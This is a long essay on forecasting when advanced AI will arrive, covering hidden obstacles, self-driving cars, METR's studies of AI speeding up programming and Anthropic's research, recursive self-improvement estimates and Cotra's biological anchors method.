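For AI, being careful often means planning for an earlier date. A company promising customers a product wants a later date that it is very unlikely to miss. But safety measures need to be ready before the AI arrives, so the people preparing them should plan for a date by which there is only a small chance that it has arrived. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, this would have meant preparing for 2027. A government that added five years to his median of 2030 to be safe would more likely than not have been too late.

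## Do unseen layers of difficulty rule out confident dates?

A forecaster who combines cases with one, three and ten missing insights still has to assign a probability to each case. Some sceptics think nobody has a basis for doing so, because some obstacles to AGI become visible only after researchers have cleared earlier ones, and nobody can yet tell how many of these layers there are. On this view, a forecaster who gives a narrow range of dates is claiming to know roughly how many layers remain, which nobody knows.

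*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, gives perhaps the clearest version of this argument. It predicted that AGI would take decades, even though AI was passing one human exam after another, because people can't see the size of some problems until they have solved part of them. Cancer is one example. Researchers first needed drugs that attack cancer cells. Then they found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, and realised that cancer is many diseases. After that they had to get drugs inside solid tumours and stop the tumours from mutating to evade them. Treatments are far better than in the 1970s, but the problem turned out to be much bigger than people thought.

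The argument also depends on a premise its supporters seldom state, that clearing the hidden layers would take long enough to affect the date. Ten obstacles that took a month each would delay AGI by less than a year.

### Steps that may not lead to the goal

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used for the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum with AI at the end, so that any improvement counts as progress. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared this to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be on its way to the moon. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

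Deep Blue could only play chess, but GPT-3 could attempt tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. Today's leading models grew out of the same approach as GPT-3, so calling it a step towards general AI now looks right. The fallacy is a good reason not to infer much from one impressive result, but how much we can infer also depends on how general the result is.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related point with a "ladder of generality" in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. Each rung is a more flexible way of computing than the one below. The floor is hardware built for a single purpose, and the rungs above it are:

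1. programmable computers
2. computers that store their own programs
3. machine learning
4. deep learning
5. pretrained models
6. models trained to follow instructions, such as the early versions of ChatGPT

Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody yet knows what the next steps toward AGI are, or whether the current path is a dead end. They also distrust extrapolation from scaling laws. *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws* (2024) quotes their argument that these laws describe only how much better a bigger model gets at predicting the next word. New abilities have appeared as models have grown, but no known regularity guarantees that this will continue. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

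That leaves open how soon the next rung might come. One possible rung came quickly, in the same year as the book, when AI companies began selling models that reason at length before they answer. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists this kind of reasoning among the landmark discoveries behind modern language models.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) presents a more recent and more demanding version of the objection. It lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, including having a body, reasoning about causes, learning from a culture and taking part in institutions, and argues that addressing one of them is not in itself progress on the others. If so, a trend in one ability would be nearly useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. But AI doesn't need a body to take over one company's research, so a long list like this weakens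 a forecast of transformative AGI much more than it weakens a forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

TsviBT, whose median forecast for AGI is about 2075, often hears that AGI could arrive at any time because the old obstacles are gone. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that somebody still has to know how to build AGI, just as a bridge doesn't hold weight merely because nothing is stopping it.

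TsviBT accepts that some things work by default. Kokotajlo's example is animal breeders, who get results without understanding genetics. Similarly, an engineer who has designed many similar parts can assume that the next design will work unless something looks wrong. But breeders start with animals that evolution has already shaped, and the engineer can draw on past designs, whereas nobody has built AGI before. With so many companies trying, one of them may find whatever ideas are missing. That is a reason to expect the ideas to arrive, but people sometimes treat it as evidence that we already have them.

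TsviBT also hears that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning or self-play. But the first working version of X is usually weak. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and evolution also relied on a kind of self-play, but playing a board game against a copy of yourself is far poorer than what animals or children do with each other. A forecaster who ticks off "self-play" after AlphaZero is therefore counting a step as done when most of it remains.

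The point about weak versions seems right. The bridge comparison is less convincing, because training a neural network is a bit like breeding animals: researchers choose what to select for and often don't know how the result works. Transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to do another, is a good example. In 2021 Mitchell called it an open problem with a subfield devoted to it. Irpan (2024) remembers when researchers got excited about a paper showing that a system trained on five tasks learned a sixth faster. Then companies trained huge models on internet text, and these could attempt a wide range of tasks without any examples. As far as Irpan knew, nobody still used the specialised techniques. The obstacle had mostly stopped mattering, although nobody had solved it the way the subfield intended.

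In early 2023 a group of AI safety researchers went much further than "no blockers". They wrote that they could think of no obstacle to AGI that they expected to last more than six months once people put effort into removing it. One reader doubted that even a third of the researchers at leading AI companies would agree.

The claim also covers only the obstacles that the group could think of. Even if each hidden obstacle also took at most six months, two in a row would take up to a year and ten would take up to five years. A forecaster who accepted the claim would therefore still need a fairly wide range of dates. Six months also looks too short for at least one obstacle, continual learning, which companies have wanted to solve for years.

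### Self-driving cars

The usual example of hidden layers is the self-driving car. In 2007, cars drove themselves successfully in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mitchell collects some of the predictions that followed. In 2015, *The Guardian* ran a headline saying that drivers would become permanent passengers from 2020. *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year. None of these predictions had come true by 2021.

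*The AI Progress Paradox* explains why the layers were hard to see. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before it can go out on the roads and meet windblown rubbish, and it has to deal with rubbish before it can drive enough miles to meet many fire engines. Some problems would have been almost impossible to list in advance. People disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and a car from the company Cruise drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete.

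According to the 2023 essay, self-driving cars still weren't ready for general use. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis at the end of 2024, but by late 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in American cities and had begun taking passengers on freeways. In early 2026 it was still expanding city by city, with a few thousand cars.

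Whether self-driving cars were late depends on the milestone. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so a forecast of driverless taxis somewhere by 2020 would have been right. More than five years later, the forecast of 10 million cars was still too high by a factor of thousands. Hidden layers of difficulty delayed the broad milestone much more than the narrow one, partly because Waymo could choose where to drive and leave harder places for later.

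In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan expects AI to learn to handle many unusual cases only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time. This learning is slower still when mistakes are harmful. An agent with your credit card can do more harm by getting something wrong than a tool that writes research reports. Cotra thinks training on games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work, and Narayanan agrees that this would count against his view if it happened.

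On this reasoning, self-driving cars are a poor guide to automating programming but a much better guide to automating nursing. Programmers also find hidden problems, but they can run thousands of tests in an afternoon without hurting anyone. The Automated Coder could therefore arrive fairly soon even with several unexpected layers of difficulty, while each new layer in a hospital might take years to find and fix.

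### Hidden ease

A problem can also be easier than it looks. Mitchell argues that people are bad at judging what will be difficult for machines, because we are largely unaware of how much work our own minds do. This made researchers too optimistic about getting machines to hold a conversation or walk down a crowded pavement. For the same reason, tasks that people find very hard, including chess, Go and complex mathematical problems, can be relatively easy for a machine.

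Experts can make this mistake about systems they study every day. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini looks back at talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021, when he thought language models were fun toys with no practical use. He now says he was clearly wrong.

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that breakthroughs can look distant even to the people about to make them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because of how they ended, and he could have found opposite ones, such as fusion, which looked closer than it was. Still, his cases show that an expert's feeling that a breakthrough is decades away is weak evidence that it is.

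So the objection also applies to confident late dates. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 forum post, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Its main reason is that AI learns slowly and inefficiently, and that making models bigger won't fix this.

If only one insight is missing and such insights take two years on average, the chance of finding it within seven years is about 97%. A forecaster who accepts that rate but puts the overall chance below 1 in 1,000 has to be about 99.9% sure that more than one insight is missing. That confidence is hard to justify because nobody can observe how many insights are missing. The forecaster could instead argue that each insight takes much longer, but that also needs strong evidence.

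Alexander makes a similar argument about timing. Sarma and colleagues call it arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting whether bigger versions of today's systems will be enough or whether AGI needs a new approach. Alexander accepts the sceptics' answer for the sake of argument and asks how long a new approach would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which a wait that has already lasted n years has an even chance of lasting at least n more. In one common version, the chance of waiting at least another x years is

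n ÷ (n + x).

This gives a 25% chance that the wait ends within n/3 years. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, dates from 2017, so as of 2026 another advance of that size has a 25% chance of arriving by 2029. An advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has the same chance of arriving by about 2031. He expects shorter waits because there are now many more researchers, and companies already have the computers to scale up a new idea quickly.

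*New Paradigms Won't Save You* is a good reply to people who think that "AGI needs a new paradigm" settles the matter. It is weaker against the idea of unseen layers of difficulty, because it assumes that one new paradigm is enough. If AGI needs two, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both in that time is about 6% if people can look for them simultaneously, and lower if one has to come first.

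### What happened to the obstacles people named

Nobody can check how long the unseen obstacles will last. The closest thing to a sample is the many visible obstacles that sceptics named between 2021 and 2025.

**Long tasks.** *A Bear Case*, from early 2025, said that language models were still as terrible at staying on target through a long task as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Software agents broke down when a codebase got complicated. The best models' time horizon has since grown from about 50 minutes to roughly the 16-hour limit of METR's January task set, so this obstacle has largely gone for software.

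**Original mathematics.** *My AI Predictions for 2027* described "deep thinking", in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. It said language models were terrible at this and owed all their recent gains to shallow thinking. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The next month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Alpöge guided the approach, so the ideas weren't all Claude's, but it is hard to argue that neither proof contains new and useful connections.

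**Reliability.** In 2025 Narayanan had seen nothing to suggest that more computing alone would make AI agents reliable. Reliability remains a problem, and in February 2026 AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor, announced a paper on measuring the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably. METR's curve gives some idea of the gap's size. If β is 1, a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. Getting from ten minutes to 16 hours takes 6.6 doublings, or about two years at 3.5 months each, so unreliability would be a delay rather than a permanent barrier. But the curve may not hold that far, because a few hundred tasks provide little evidence about failures that happen 1% of the time.

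A standard language model lacks continual learning, the ability people have to keep learning on the job, because it stops changing when its training ends. Agents can partly make up for this by keeping notes and reading them later. Kokotajlo still counted continual learning as missing when he compared his 2023 scenario with what had happened. TsviBT doubted that continual learning would be enough, because a model that kept training in today's way would still need far more data than a person to form a new concept.

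*35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* compares the data efficiency of a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with that of Waymo's cars, which had logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. The gap is still large, but it matters less for driving than it seems because Waymo can copy what one car learns to all the others. It matters more for a job at a small firm, where there may be only a few examples to learn from.

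Models began to succeed at long software tasks and original mathematics within about two years. In both areas, a computer can check much of the work, so companies can train models on huge numbers of attempts. TsviBT had said that language models do well on tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with data, and that people overrate them because other kinds of task are harder to demonstrate. The claim about scoring has held up quite well, but models now also do well on long software tasks. Their original mathematics is strong evidence against the view that they mostly recombine what is already in their data.

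Five obstacles are a small sample, and the unseen ones may be harder than those people could already name. Still, anyone who thought in early 2025 that each of the five would take a decade to overcome should have changed their mind about how long such obstacles last.

When AI succeeds at mathematics, a sceptic can conclude that mathematics didn't need deep thinking after all. *The AI Progress Paradox* defends this sort of revision, and it is sometimes fair. People once assumed that a computer would have to think in general to play chess, and chess programs showed that it didn't. But if sceptics decide that every obstacle AI overcomes was never a real one, no result could count against their argument. They can avoid this by saying in advance what result would. Narayanan did so when Cotra described an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive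 to sell. He said that it would be "super convincing".

There is also some evidence of new layers of difficulty. METR found a gap between AI's coding and its judgement, which nobody could have measured very well while models were still failing at the coding. But forecasters had already named research judgement as a separate difficulty, so it was hardly unseen, though they didn't know how big it would be.

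### Planning for many possible dates

Unseen layers of difficulty are a good reason for a wide distribution with a long tail of late dates, but they don't justify giving near dates almost no chance. The right width depends on the milestone, since automating coding has fewer possible sources of surprise than automating nearly all valuable work. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it will probably also remain difficult to predict when progress will level off and how capable AI will be by then.

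Ord reaches the same conclusion from disagreement among experts. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that anyone with a narrow range of dates has to assume that many smart, well-informed people are almost certainly wrong, though such people often turn out to see things more clearly. The argument is persuasive as long as the experts have looked at the same evidence, but it would be less so if half of them hadn't updated their views since 2023.

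A wide range of forecast dates can become an excuse for not preparing. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal, because experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. An official who picks the most convenient date from a wide forecast makes the same mistake. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they may not agree until AI is already transforming the world, when most useful preparations would take too long to complete.

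Planning for the single most likely period also leaves out too much. On Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks has these chances of arriving in each US presidential term:

| Presidential term | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the next term would be ready for about a third of the possibilities.

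Ord recommends a portfolio of work that covers both early and late arrival of AI. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more for the case where AI arrives early, when the world is least prepared. People who already work on AI risk may instead neglect projects that take years, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have much effect, and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If that chance were 60%, the book would keep only 40%, and its value before this reduction would have to be at least two and a half times that of the best quick project for it to be worth writing.

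Plans for late dates also have to work in a different world. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies might lead the field, China might make far more of its own chips, and people might be much angrier about AI. A policy designed around today's companies and politicians could be useless by then, but trained people and basic research would probably still help.

No single person has to plan for every possible AGI arrival date, but somebody should check that the group as a whole does. TsviBT describes how a group can fail to do this even if everyone in it correctly believes that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. Each funder pays for only the few projects it ranks highest, which all help within ten years. Projects that would help in thirty years get no funding, and eventually people stop proposing them.

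## Does easier access to tools bring advanced AI sooner?

Researchers find the missing steps to advanced AI faster when they have better tools. People were making this argument well before AI could write useful code. In an old LessWrong thread, *Request for help with economic analysis related to AI forecasting*, someone asked how much existing computers help people develop better AI.

One commenter had heard of a researcher who went from university to university, running a punch-card program whenever a computer had spare time. The researcher waited months or years for results that a modern computer could produce in seconds. Another commenter pointed out that people with time on a supercomputer don't use it to try a hundred slight variations of a failed idea. Once the same work runs on a desktop computer, thousands of people can experiment all night. Better programming languages and debugging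 tools also help, and the commenter thought a student could now write in hours what once took someone with a doctorate weeks.

Another programmer in the thread was less impressed. They had recently spent a day or two on 200 lines of code. They guessed that drafting everything by hand would at most have doubled the time, because most of the work was thinking, which a faster computer doesn't speed up.

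Easier access to tools could bring advanced AI sooner in three ways: more people can experiment, each of them can try more things, and some will discover things nobody was looking for. Deep learning has a long enough history to check all three.

### What deep learning owed to cheap chips

The best-supported effect of easier access to tools is faster trials. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng used a graphics chip to train a network in about a day, instead of the several weeks an ordinary processor needed. If "several" means three, 20 attempts in a row would take about 20 days instead of 60 weeks.

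These chips were cheap because of video games. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were making close to 100 million a year before ChatGPT came out, mostly for game graphics. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, needed only two gaming cards and about six days to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom.

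Anyone could have bought the graphics cards that Alex Krizhevsky used to train AlexNet, but his supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, had worked on neural networks for decades. AlexNet is therefore better evidence that cheap chips help students in good laboratories than that they help hobbyists.

Hobbyists have made discoveries too. In June 2023, a hobbyist called kaiokendev found a simple way to make a language model handle longer texts than those in its training. Researchers at Meta published the same method that month, so the hobbyist's work hardly made it available any sooner. Another hobbyist soon posted an improved version, which may have saved more time. Extra experimenters bring advanced AI sooner only if they find something that others wouldn't have found soon anyway.

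The LessWrong thread's main example is weight initialisation, which means choosing the numbers a network has before training starts. Very deep networks used to be almost impossible to train because the signal faded on its way through the layers. Roughly, each layer multiplies the size of the signal by

√n × σ,

where n is the number of inputs to each artificial neuron and σ is the typical size of the starting weights. With 100 inputs and weights of about 0.05, every layer halves the signal, and after 20 layers only a millionth of it is left. With weights of about 0.1 the factor is 1, and the signal survives.

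A commenter said that people worked this out only after faster computers let them experiment with deep networks, although they could have discovered it in the 1990s. Yann LeCun and colleagues had discovered most of it by 1998, when they recommended a similar rule, but few people could then train networks deep enough for it to matter much. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published their better-known version in 2010, after studying why deep networks trained so badly. They were working on a known problem, so this is a better example of faster trials than of accidental discovery.

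A 2017 result from OpenAI fits the accidental kind better. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one of its internal units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though they hadn't trained it to do that. The experiment ran on four graphics chips for a month, and it encouraged OpenAI to develop the GPT models.

A forecaster can't list a discovery like this as a step in advance, although it may make a listed step unnecessary. It is also hard to estimate how often such discoveries happen, because people remember the lucky experiments and forget the rest.

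Even a very useful tool can take years to have an effect. Nvidia released software for running general calculations on its graphics chips in 2007, five years before researchers used such chips to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Tools also become specialised. PyTorch, a free software library, handles much of the routine work of training neural networks, but it would be less help with an approach that didn't use neural networks. If AGI needs a very different method, researchers may have to rebuild some of their tools.

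### Harder ideas and scarce computers

Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Another commenter in the thread noted that matching an old result now takes far less work, but that the "effort to halve errors from existing levels" hasn't fallen in the same way.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as

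research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers.

For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen by roughly 7% a year.

Chip designers had excellent computers throughout this period and still needed 18 times as many people. Their better tools helped keep the trend steady. A forecaster who extends a steady trend in AI therefore already assumes that tools will keep improving, and should move the date earlier only if tools will improve faster than before.

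Home computers also can't run the largest experiments. In 2017 Google researchers trained the original transformer in a few days on one machine with eight chips, which a university could have afforded. Three years later, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. On a gaming card that performs 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, that would take

3 × 10²³ ÷ (3 × 10¹³) = 10¹⁰ seconds,

or more than 300 years. Hobbyists can still try ideas on small models, but some methods that work on small models don't help large ones, so somebody with a lot of chips has to check.

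Companies with a lot of chips also want more. In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the whole industry is short of computing power and that Google's supply in 2026 depends on decisions he made in 2024. A company therefore can't respond to a good idea by doubling its chips the next month. Pichai still thinks some scarcity is useful because it pushes researchers to find more efficient algorithms.

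Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, partly because factories could switch from making other chips to making AI chips. Once most of the suitable factories have switched, further growth depends more on building new ones.

Extra researchers also help less when each insight depends on the one before. Suppose AGI needs ten insights in sequence. Each takes one group 18 months to find and six more months to test, so a single group needs 20 years. Ten groups searching independently might cut the search to about two months per insight, for a total of 6.5 years. Going from ten groups to a thousand would save only about 18 more months, because the ten rounds of testing still take five years.

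### How much the slow parts matter

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same,

speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI makes 80% of research ten times faster, the whole becomes

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster.

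| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 1.7x | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 1.9x | 6.9x | 20x |

When AI already does half of the work quickly, speeding up that half further hardly matters, and extending AI to another part of the work helps much more. Economists sometimes call the slow parts "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, use the idea to explain why automation may lead to less explosive growth than some people expect.

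The same arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose AGI is ten years away, with six years of research followed by four years of building chip factories and power stations. If research became twice as fast, it would take three years and the total would be seven. Even if research became instant, construction would still take four years.

Construction might overlap with the research instead. If both start today, the six years of research determine the date. Doubling research speed cuts the research to three years, but construction still takes four, so the date moves from six years away to four. Even faster research wouldn't bring the date any closer unless it also sped up construction or reduced the number of chips needed.

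Amdahl's formula assumes that the slow part of the work doesn't change. That may be too pessimistic for AI research, because people who have more time to think can choose better experiments and get by with fewer. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research as a combination of thinking and computing power, and asks how well one can replace the other. A standard formula for this is

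research speed = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is the amount of thinking, C is computing power, both start at 1, and a higher ρ makes it easier to replace one with the other. Suppose AI multiplies the thinking by 100 and the chips stay the same. If ρ is −1, research becomes only twice as fast, which is what Amdahl's formula gives when half of the work becomes 100 times faster. If ρ is close to 0, research becomes ten times as fast, and if ρ is 0.5, about 30 times. Someone who is unsure about ρ should therefore be very unsure about how much difference millions of AI researchers would make.

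### Does AI make programmers faster?

The person who started the LessWrong thread wanted to track how much of AI research computers do by their share of the budget. One reply used a simple economic model to show why this could fail. If output is X^a × Y^b, where X is computing and Y is human work, a company that maximises its profit always spends the fraction a/(a + b) of its budget on computing. Computers can become ten times cheaper and far more useful without changing that fraction.

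Another reply suggested asking researchers how much longer their work would take with a slide rule. People at AI companies now make similar estimates of how much longer their work would take without AI, but METR's 2025 trial is a good reason not to rely on them.

In that trial, 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which the programmers could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. According to IBM, the programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

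METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in its February 2026 update:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original programmers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

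METR considers the later results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some people worked on other tasks while their AI agents were running, which made it hard to time their work accurately.

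The two trials suggest that AI went from slowing these programmers down to speeding them up in less than a year. They are very weak evidence of how large the benefit is now, because the programmers who stood to gain the most were the least willing to take part.

METR's May 2026 survey used people's own estimates instead. The typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. That difference makes sense, since people can use AI to quickly do things that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

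AI companies have reported larger numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In informal polls that October, staff using its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

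Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a way to interpret such claims. If AI makes staff four times as productive, the company should be just as happy to give up AI and have every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The article expresses doubt that Anthropic's earlier figure of 4x met this standard, so 12x would need even stronger evidence.

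A 12-fold gain on some tasks could still mean a much smaller gain for the company as a whole. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the total speed-up would be 2x by Amdahl's formula.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR reached about the same figure from Anthropic's internal data. Over 11 weeks, it saw results for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 key staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

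The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one.

METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Its rough estimate was 80%, again with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. AI contributed mostly by assisting people and was not yet making many important contributions on its own.

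This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up a whole company, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up could help others go faster too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.

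METR's figure could also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. According to the news agency AP, METR warned that the acceleration may apply only to tasks a computer can grade, and that the index may understate Anthropic's earlier progress. Naam adds that Anthropic was behind its competitors, so some of the acceleration seen publicly came from catching up.

A new method can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to models that reason before they answer. METR itself thinks causes other than AI's help were important in late 2025.

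According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano concluded that faster growth in companies' spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves AI's own contribution uncertain. This contradicts METR less directly than it seems to, because METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If those inputs explain more of the acceleration than METR thought, then 80% is too high.

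### Google's different account

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, AI was writing more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input. People were also still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

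Google's figures are closer to METR's than the two conclusions suggest. Its internal index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month until April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. That is 30% faster, which matches the low end of METR's range. The difference was not statistically significant, but a few months of data are too few to rule out a real speed-up of that size. Google attributed its newest model's above-trend result to greater investment and computing power.

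By late November the company's explanation had changed. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, attributed the recent leap in its models to AI helping to improve itself. The October account deserves more weight because it included numbers, although part of it relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

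AI can also save researchers time without speeding up the slowest part of their work. Suppose it saves a biologist seven hours in a 40-hour week, a speed-up of about 1.2x. If the biologist spends those hours thinking of new hypotheses but the laboratory can't run experiments any faster, more hypotheses wait to be tested and results arrive no sooner.

AI researchers do most of their testing on chips, so they don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. But they can still have more ideas than computing power to test them. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, including in computing power for experiments, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in its answer.

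### Can the speed-up feed itself?

A forecaster also has to decide whether the speed-up will keep growing. Better AI helps researchers find improvements, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has to grow to keep it improving. It estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months. Suppose research effort has to double every year to keep this up, so that each doubling of effort produces two doublings of efficiency. If AI did all the research, the same chips could then run four times as many AI researchers. The next round needs only twice as many, so progress would accelerate. If a doubling of effort produced only half a doubling of efficiency, each round would take longer than the last.

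The paper argues that the accelerating case is more likely, because software has been improving faster than research effort has been growing. It also discusses two obstacles, the limited number of chips for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model, but says more efficient algorithms will probably reduce both.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists, estimates the strength of the feedback that exists now. Suppose AI that is 10% better makes research 4% more productive, and this in turn makes AI another 2% better. The loop returns a fifth of the original improvement, so its strength is 0.2. Adding up all the later rounds gives

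1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … = 1.25,

which means that the loop makes the original improvement 25% larger and then dies out. It becomes self-sustaining only at a strength of 1. The economists' rough calculation puts the current strength below that, but rising.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did the research alone. This conflicts with Forethought's estimate, and neither side has good data on how hard the next ideas will be to find. The economists' estimate is easier to reconcile with Forethought's, because the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

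A forecaster can still give useful date estimates without settling this. On the path with six years of research and four of construction, a steady research speed-up of 1.3x gives a total of 8.6 years, and 3x gives six. If the speed-up keeps growing, the total approaches four years but can't go below it unless construction also gets faster. A forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher is much more sensitive to the speed-up, because that milestone doesn't depend on building the factories and power stations. If it needs only the six years of research, the same range of speed-ups puts it between two and 4.6 years away.

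## How do current models turn a chain of estimates into a date?

Most models work out how far AI is from some threshold and divide that distance by how fast AI is approaching it. They differ in how they measure the distance and in their assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own progress along the way.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford enough computing to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. People call her method "biological anchors" because she guessed how much computing the training would take by comparison with living things.

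Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the steps. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Cotra made five guesses at how many AGI would need, for example by assuming that it needs about as much computing as a human brain, and took a weighted average. She then estimated how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how much more efficient algorithms would become. Together these give the growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computing adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. The wait is

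years = log₁₀(effective compute needed ÷ effective compute available) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year.

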